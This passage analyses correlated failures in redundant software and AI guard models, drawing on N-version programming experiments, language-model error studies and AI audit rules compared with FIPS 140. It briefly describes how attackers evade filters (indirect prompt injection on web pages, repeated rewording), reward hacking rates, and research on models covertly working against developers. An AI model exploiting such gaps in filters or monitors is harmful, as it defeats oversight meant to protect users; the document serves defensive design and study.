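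Microsoft adopted the idea too, announcing in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code in this way. Geer felt "total vindication" about the company's direction, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). But in an article for ACM Queue, he called the question of whether identical computers help or harm security both the most valid argument and the most puzzling question about monocultures.

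Automated diversity helps only when an attack depends on the details that the computer varies. It would have done little against Heartbleed, because the attacker did not need to know any memory addresses. It would not have helped with ROCA either, because the library gave every key the same structure. A guard model's mistakes come from its training, so copies arranged differently in memory would still let the same harmful request through.

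### Knight and Leveson's experiment

To avoid shared flaws that automated diversity cannot remove, developers can have different people write the program from scratch. Engineers had already tried this in systems where failure could kill people. In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a voting program accepts the majority answer.

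The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part because parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, an experiment with multiple versions of a program, notes that the same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not wear, and two teams can make the same mistake.

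If versions of a program fail independently, adding more of them reduces failures very quickly. Two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million. Designers already relied on versions not failing together. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg.

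In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of radar points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

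The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 examples with correct answers for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs, using 15 computers between May and September 1984. Each program produced 241 results per input, most of them intermediate. The researchers counted a failure if any result differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

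Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

They suspected that people make the same mistakes on difficult problems even when they work alone. The students they asked gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later examined the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). They found that two programs could fail on the same input because of different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, if the input was hard for both.

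Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported that an average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a group of three programs that voted failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group's failure rate would have been roughly 0.00015%, more than 20 times lower. The extra versions were therefore worth adding, but an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated how safe they made the system.

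### The criticism of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which Knight and Leveson wrote about five years after the first results, quotes their objections. Knight and Leveson chose the quotations, so this is the dispute as they presented it.

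Avizienis said the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. He thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Joseph, one of the former students, called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for software on which lives depend. The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages. The UCLA team removed 82 faults before accepting those versions, and only one pair of the faults was identical.

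In response to the complaint about quality, Knight and Leveson noted that their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They accepted that the UCLA tests might have been deliberately difficult. They also pointed out that the researchers in the six-language experiment had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ.

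The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. The programmers used a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the experiment. The group again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. As in the first experiment, voting among three programs reduced failures considerably, here from an average rate of 0.6% to 0.02%.

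Joseph made a better point about what should count as a failure. If three versions give three different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system can detect the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. This is true of an aircraft that must keep flying, but some systems have a safe fallback. Their own paper describes how the Swedish railway turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A filter on a chatbot's output also has a fairly safe fallback, because it can block a message when two guard models disagree. This blocks some harmless messages, but a harmful one gets through only when both models miss it.

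Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions of an extremely reliable program fail independently. Joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to observe them. The same problem applies to fatal flaws in encryption libraries, which may be years apart, but guard models make mistakes often enough for researchers to count the joint ones.

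### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out that AI systems that write code have made extra versions much cheaper. But the versions they write may resemble one another, because the models learn from much of the same public code.

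In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct code. They used the same specification, five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 programs on one million random inputs.

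More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures had been independent. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they are nearly in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

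Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They called this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

That average overstates the benefit for a typical program. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, which is much closer to 131. Voting was very good at overruling the one bad program, and no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, because two programs that had made it would outvote a third that had not.

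The experiment used only one specification, which researchers have discussed in print since the 1980s. Agents might share fewer mistakes on a clearer specification, or more on a problem with less published material. Even so, a developer who asks three AI companies for three versions of a safety filter has some reason to check whether they fail on the same inputs.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

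Most studies of shared errors in AI compare how language models answer questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions and the other with 349 models and about 12,000. For each pair of models, it counted how often they chose the same answer when both were wrong.

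On the smaller leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, whose questions usually had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

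One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Models with different names on a leaderboard may behave almost identically, just as FIPS certificates with different names can cover the same module.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so shared error may not account for the whole difference.

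Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one AI model checks another. They needed a measure of similarity that would not rise simply because both models were good. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure builds on an earlier one that subtracts this chance overlap:

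similarity = (observed overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (1 − chance overlap)

If the two models overlapped on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count different wrong answers as a disagreement, and to use the probability each model gives each answer instead of only its final choice.

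Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. In a second experiment, AI judges marked other models' answers without an answer key and gave higher marks to the models most similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the marked models' actual accuracy.

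The results suggest that a guard model may accept an answer it would have given itself. But Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, because they had no reliable way to measure similarity in free text. They also found only a correlation between similarity and favourable marks. To show that similarity causes the favourable marks, they would need to make a model less similar without making it worse.

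Later studies found shared errors in other kinds of tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59 between models. Averaging 30 estimates with that correlation reduces error no more than averaging about 1.65 independent ones.

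Combining unequal models can give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions and a majority vote decided the final answer. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

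### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

The model of four libraries depends on how often three or four fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, showed that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this. Suppose three filters are each wrong half the time. In one case, either none or two are wrong at once. In the other, either one or all three are wrong. Within each case, every possible combination is equally likely. Any two of the filters look independent in both cases, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second case and never in the first.

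Chen describes joint failure with a formula that has the same structure as the four-library model:

chance that all m models are wrong = π + (1 − π) × α^m

Here π is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, and α is each model's chance of being wrong on the remaining questions. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but π stays the same. In the library model with common flaws, π is 0.6%, so adding more libraries would not reduce the chance of total failure below 0.6%.

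Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 difficult maths problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. He then estimated this rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using a standard statistical formula called a Gaussian copula, and got only 2.3%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends using the same kind of formula to choose which models to combine, which may make a group of models look safer than it is.

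Chen's result rests on few events, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. He is the sole author and works at a private company. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail at once. But he found the same pattern in programming, where all 18 models he tested failed on 5 of 63 hard problems.

The question format made a large difference. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model was wrong on 10. The difference is partly due to guessing, since with dozens of models and only four options, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice studies may therefore make joint failure look rarer than it is in tasks without options.

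### How far guard models agree

Guard models are less varied than their number suggests. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models and moderation services on the same data. Five were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and NVIDIA made two others by further training Llama Guard, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). So seven of the 19 belong to one family, much as BoringSSL and AWS-LC descend from OpenSSL. Others have different origins. Google built ShieldGemma on its own Gemma 2 model, and the research institute AI2 built WildGuard on a model from the French company Mistral.

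*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured how closely three of these guard models agreed about the same AI responses. It used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement in the same way as the similarity formula above, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, while the two pairs that included ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48.

The models flagged similar shares of responses as harmful: 14% for Llama Guard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard. These rates and the kappa of 0.66 imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard disagreed on about one response in ten. WildGuard flagged nearly 90% of the responses that Llama Guard flagged, but Llama Guard flagged only about 60% of those that WildGuard flagged. ShieldGemma's flags overlapped less with those of either other model.

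Some of the disagreement helps anyone who wants to combine guard models, because two models can't be making the same mistake when their verdicts differ. But these figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so they don't show which model was right. The models may also be following different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, found that safety policies were inconsistent across guard models and test datasets. A response that is acceptable under one company's policy may break another's, so two models can disagree without either being wrong by its own rules.

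Studies that score guard models against human labels come closer to measuring mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models on the same data using F1, which combines the share of harmful content a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The four best scored between 82.8 and 84.9 out of 100. Such close scores don't show whether the models miss the same content, since two models that each miss 15% of harmful requests could miss the same ones or entirely different ones.

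In other tests, the guards differ a great deal. *OSGuard* (2026) tested models that check the actions of AI agents operating a computer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT 5.1 and 19.7 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between the last two was within the margin of error. If a regulator encouraged developers to divide evenly among these three for diversity, two-thirds of them would be using a much weaker guard. The example of four libraries at 5% has the same problem, but its difference was assumed rather than measured.

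### Two filters in a row

Developers can also put two guard models in the same product, so that a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. This differs from the four libraries, where each system used only one, because the second guard model protects every user.

If two filters each miss 2% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of those requests. Of a million harmful requests, 20,000 would get past a single filter used alone and 400 would get past both.

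If the second filter misses 60% of what the first one misses, both miss 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%, and 12,000 of the million requests get through. The second filter still stops 40% of what the first lets past, but the number of failures is 30 times what a developer who assumed independence would expect.

The 60% is an assumption about how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. It is unrelated to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Chen's correlations between models' right and wrong answers, which averaged 0.27 on programming problems and 0.53 on maths, give a rough idea of the figure needed here. If two filters each missed 2% of harmful requests, those correlations would mean that the second misses about 28% or 54% of what the first misses, so 0.6% or 1.1% of harmful requests would get past both.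 But Chen's models made many more errors than such a filter, and judging whether a request is harmful is a different task from solving a maths problem.

Real filters may also miss much more than 2%. A guard model that misses 15% of harmful requests, and whose alarms are right 85% of the time, would have an F1 score of 85, about the same as the best models in *Safety Reconstructed*. Two such filters would together miss 2.25% if their misses were independent, and 9% if the second missed 60% of the requests the first missed.

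When either of two filters can block a request, overlap between their errors has the advantage of reducing false alarms. Two filters that each block 2% of harmless requests would together block almost 4% if their errors were independent, but only 2.8% if the second wrongly blocked 60% of what the first did. A developer who chooses two very different filters to catch more harm will therefore probably block more harmless requests too.

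Researchers could measure how much guard models' errors overlap without new tests. A study like *Poly-Guard* already has 19 verdicts on each example, but scores such as F1 and recall describe each model separately. Anyone with the individual verdicts could count the harmful examples that two or more models missed. Goel and colleagues have asked developers to publish each model's prediction on each example alongside the usual benchmark scores.

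## What AI certification rules cover, compared with FIPS 140

A developer choosing a guard model in late 2026 can compare benchmark scores, but none of the models appears to have an equivalent of a FIPS 140 certificate. The new American laws mostly provide for checks on AI companies or their auditors. The European Union's rules cover whole AI systems, and a few private schemes test models or finished products.

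### Companies and their auditors

Illinois has the strictest AI audit rule of any US state. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as going further than the California and New York laws because developers must hire an outside auditor. The audit rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From January 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. An independent auditor must check every year whether the company has complied with the Act.

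The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that preceded the final text, requires the auditor to report whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The company's plan must describe how it reduces the risks it finds and how it uses outsiders to test whether its protections work. A guard model would matter only as one of those protections, so an auditor might check that the company ran the tests it promised but not test the guard model itself.

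A company that made only guard models would probably not be subject to the audit, because guard models are usually small and trained with far less computing than the Act's threshold.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The second creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering.

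Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and the office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law a voluntary framework. The agency must also state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system or model.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 were closer to FIPS 140. The law firm Pillsbury described a version in which private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, giving their developers a defence against some lawsuits. The maker of a guard model might have been able to get it certified under that version. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later draft with minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. The legislature dropped both ideas. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

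The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duty, also covers companies. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

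The outside auditor's job is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A filter is a control, so an auditor could examine one. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore use the same guard model and receive assessments that can't be compared.

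OpenAI has started to carry out its part by naming, in November, four outside organisations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo's and METR's work comes closest to testing AI safety components, but the results will apply to OpenAI's internal systems, which other developers can't install.

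Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors at OpenAI had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). FIPS 140 has an advantage here because its test standard specifies what evidence a vendor must provide for each requirement, while an assessor at OpenAI has to negotiate for it.

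### Models, products and the EU's safety components

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public comparison of general-purpose models called the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. The tracker scores models but doesn't certify anything. Its 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA, cover subjects including cybersecurity, data protection and content safety. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The best models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, did this in 0.7% to 9.5% of tests.

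Two private certificates are closer to FIPS 140 in form. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so the certificate belongs to the organisation. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, products that carry out tasks for a user. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article, describes a new offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls. The offering includes technical tests of the agent, which assessors repeat every quarter.

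The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Among permitted systems, those for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, face the strictest requirements. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The high-risk requirements did not yet apply in late 2026.

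The Act also uses the phrase "safety component", but in a different sense. The 2024 text defines it as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A safety component is high-risk under the Act only if it is used in running critical infrastructure, or if it belongs to a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. A chatbot's filter arguably performs a safety function, but an ordinary chatbot meets neither of these conditions.

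The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, covers safety components that manufacturers sell separately for use in machinery, and requires outside assessment of those that use self-evolving machine learning. An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near. This is the nearest parallel to a certified guard model, though the danger is physical and a machine's surroundings are much more predictable than the messages people send to a chatbot.

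| Scheme | Unit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Audits begin in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditor | Criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 |
| White House accord | Company | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI system | Not yet applicable |
| AIUC-1 | AI agent | Voluntary |
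| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Model | Publishes scores, no certificates |

FIPS 140 gave government suppliers a reason to use validated modules, but none of these schemes gives a developer a reason to buy a certified guard model. An AI company that had to meet Illinois's requirements could use any filter, or several, and would have to explain its choice to the auditor.

### Six choices in a certification scheme

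Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. In the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott notes that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. Desai also relies on the experience of accountants and security assessors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, is more cautious, citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

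FIPS 140 doesn't seem to have come up much in this debate. It is a better parallel than accounting for a guard model, because FIPS 140 laboratories test a particular piece of software that many customers can use, though accounting is a better parallel for an audit of a whole company. The table compares FIPS 140 with the Illinois audit and the EU's high-risk rules.

| Choice | FIPS 140 | Illinois audit | EU high-risk rules |
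|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One version of a module | A company's compliance and controls | An AI system |
| Test | Known answers, documents and source code | Review of records and controls | Documents and test results, often checked only by the provider |
| Who pays | The vendor | The developer | The provider |
| Reuse | Other vendors may embed or copy the module | None between companies | No separate certificate for a part such as a filter |
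| Updates | Revalidation for most changes to the code | A new audit every year | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| Withdrawal | The CMVP revokes the certificate or lists it as historical | No certificate to withdraw, but fines | A notified body suspends or withdraws its certificate |

### Where a guard model's boundary would go

A guard model needs other software to filter messages. The developer puts each message into a prompt template, a fixed text that specifies what to detect and how to answer. The model returns a score for how likely the message is to be harmful, and the product blocks messages that score above a threshold. Some guard models also accept a written policy from the developer that defines what counts as harmful.

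Suppose a laboratory tests a guard model at a threshold of 0.5 and finds that it misses 2% of harmful requests. A developer whose customers complain about false alarms then raises the threshold to 0.9, and the same model misses 8%. These figures are invented, but raising the threshold never catches more harmful requests and usually catches fewer. A certificate that covered only the model would still be valid, though the filter would let through four times as many harmful requests.

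The certificate could therefore include the threshold and the template. The security policy for OpenSSL's module similarly specified exactly how users must build it. But a developer who changed one word of the template would then have an uncertified filter, just as changing one line of OpenSSL's module required a new validation. A more practical certificate might fix the template and allow any threshold up to a stated value, since lowering the threshold can only make the filter block more.

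Even this would not cover the product, which controls which messages reach the guard model. The product might check what a user types but not the web pages that an AI agent opens, although attackers can hide instructions there. One Gray Swan benchmark tests models against this attack, called indirect prompt injection. The product might also cut off the end of a long message before checking it, or let messages through whenever the guard model is slow to reply.

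These faults would be outside the boundary, as Heartbleed was. An assessment of the whole product, like AIUC-1's or the EU's, is more likely to find them, as is an Illinois auditor who looks at how a company uses its controls. But the result applies to only one product or company, so the next developer to install the same guard model would need a new assessment.

### Known answers and samples

Known-answer tests work for AES because each input has one correct output. No list of correct answers can cover everything people might type into a chatbot, so a laboratory would have to test a guard model on a sample of requests and estimate how often it fails.

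Suppose a guard model misses 60 of 3,000 harmful test requests, or 2%. Another 3,000 requests would probably give a slightly different rate. A standard calculation, the Wilson 95% confidence interval, puts the true miss rate between about 1.6% and 2.6%. If users sent a million similar harmful requests, between 16,000 and 26,000 would get through. The laboratory would need about four times as many test requests to halve the width of this range.

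The estimated miss rate holds only for requests like those in the sample. If the sample contained only direct requests in English, the estimate would not cover requests in Estonian, requests in code or harmful questions split into several innocent-looking ones.

It also doesn't account for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 different wordings would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a guard model that detects one wording will probably detect similar ones. But attackers also learn from each refusal and can share a wording that works.

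A pass mark can also let a substandard model through by chance. Suppose the rule allows no more than 60 misses in 3,000, and a vendor submits a guard model whose true miss rate is 2.2%. The model should fail, but it has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing by luck. If the vendor can resubmit the same model and have it tested on a new sample each time, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 57%. FIPS 140 also lets vendors resubmit after a failure, but this does no harm in algorithm testing because wrong code keeps producing the wrong ciphertext.

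A laboratory could require the whole confidence interval to be below 2%, which would allow at most 44 misses. This would fail many models that are slightly better than 2%, and vendors would have to pay for larger tests to avoid that. The laboratory would also need new questions for each test, because a vendor could train its model on the old ones and raise its score without making the model better at anything else.

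Somebody must also decide which requests count as harmful. Guard models follow different safety policies, so a laboratory can't score their answers until it has chosen a policy. That policy would play a similar role to FIPS 140's list of approved algorithms. If the official policy left out some kind of harm, every certified guard model might miss it, and testing against that policy would not reveal the gap, just as laboratories could not have found the weakness in Dual EC by testing against the standard.

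### Who pays and who checks the result

FIPS 140 vendors choose and pay their laboratories, and the AI rules follow the same model. The engrossed Illinois text bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. California's SB 813 similarly allows designated auditors to accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but not on terms that depend on the findings.

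These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract, like a FIPS laboratory, still has a reason to please the customer. Under FIPS 140, the CMVP at least reviews every laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Illinois has no equivalent reviewer. The company sends a redacted report to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general, but the law doesn't require either to approve it.

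California regulates the auditors instead. The state agency must write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records. People will be able to report misconduct through the registry, so officials may learn about a bad audit only when somebody complains.

Desai finds the White House accord weaker than this. It doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could then assess them, which NIST forbids for FIPS laboratories. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her description is still accurate, since the accord requires only "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

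Gray Swan pays for its public benchmarks itself and keeps editorial control over the results. This removes direct payment by the companies being tested, but Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories and developed most of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own AI models. Gray Swan has a published conflict-of-interest policy, and outsiders can examine its results. Benchmarks funded by the tester continue only as long as the tester finds them worth the expense.

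### Reusing a certificate

Under FIPS 140, many vendors can use one vendor's validation to satisfy the same buyers. But a small company that builds a product on a large developer's model can't present the developer's Illinois audit as evidence that its own product is safe, because the auditor examined how the developer managed its risks.

The AI laws do encourage reuse of compliance work between regulators. California's agency must try to accept audits that companies have already had under substantially similar rules, and the engrossed Illinois text would let a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, if one existed. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Such reuse saves a company from repeating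 the same audit for several governments, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt another company's software.

The EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. A guard model's maker could be such a supplier, though the rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. The supplier's documents would help many customers, but each customer would still need a conformity assessment for its own system. Suppliers with good paperwork might still have an advantage, much as OpenSSL's ready-made documentation attracted vendors who wanted private-label validations.

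### Updates and pre-approved change plans

Updates would be a bigger problem for guard models than for encryption modules. AES has not changed since 2001, but people keep inventing new ways to get around AI filters, so a guard model that stayed the same for five years would be nearly useless. If every retraining required a new certificate, developers would have to choose between the certified version and the corrected one, as OpenSSL's users did.

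Most of the AI rules handle this by repeating the assessment. Illinois requires an annual audit, and developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. The engrossed text requires each developer to explain in its own plan how it decides that a change is substantial. Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). AIUC-1's quarterly tests are the most frequent, but a guard model can change several times in three months.

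Medical-device regulators have tried another approach. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI calls for three parts:

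- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the method of retraining and the results that the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

A guard model's plan might let the vendor retrain it every week on harmful requests it had missed. The template, threshold and policy would stay the same. Before each release, the vendor would test the new version on 3,000 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones not used in training. It could release the version only if misses and false alarms stayed below agreed limits, and it would have to publish the results. Adding a new language or category of harm would be outside the plan and would need a full assessment.

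The EU AI Act contains a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act explicitly applies this to systems that continue to learn after release, if the technical documents describe the changes. Most providers assess their own high-risk systems, so they would often approve their own plans too, whereas in the US medical system the FDA has to agree to such plans.

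Such a plan might have helped OpenSSL in 2007, when its correction to the random-number generator had to wait for CMVP approval. With an approved plan for small corrections, the developers could have run a fixed set of tests, sent the results to the laboratory and released the new version that week. The CMVP must approve each fix even under its quicker route for listed vulnerabilities.

Change plans work best for changes that a vendor can predict, and a new kind of attack may require a change that nobody planned. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If a vendor made 50 weekly updates, each with a 5% chance of passing despite being worse than the limit, about two or three bad versions a year would get through. Somebody also has to check that the vendor follows the plan. An auditor could do this by repeating a few of the tests, which would cost much less than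 validating every version.

### Withdrawing approval

The CMVP can revoke a bad module's certificate, but most of the AI schemes have no certificate to revoke. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues, and failing to have an audit counts as a violation. An unfavourable audit doesn't by itself take a model off the market. Bogen objects to outside testing because testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

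California can suspend a designated auditor or remove one from the registry. But SB 813 doesn't specify what happens to reports the auditor has already signed, so customers might keep relying on them.

The EU rules are the closest to FIPS 140. A notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate it has issued if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem. Certificates also expire after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the other high-risk uses.

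If a certifier revoked the certificate of a widely shared guard model, thousands of products could lose their approved filter on the same day, as dozens of vendors lost their validated status in 2007. Some developers might switch the filter off, which would be worse than keeping a faulty one. The certifier could instead set a deadline for installing the corrected version and, if the fault were serious, require an additional filter in the meantime.

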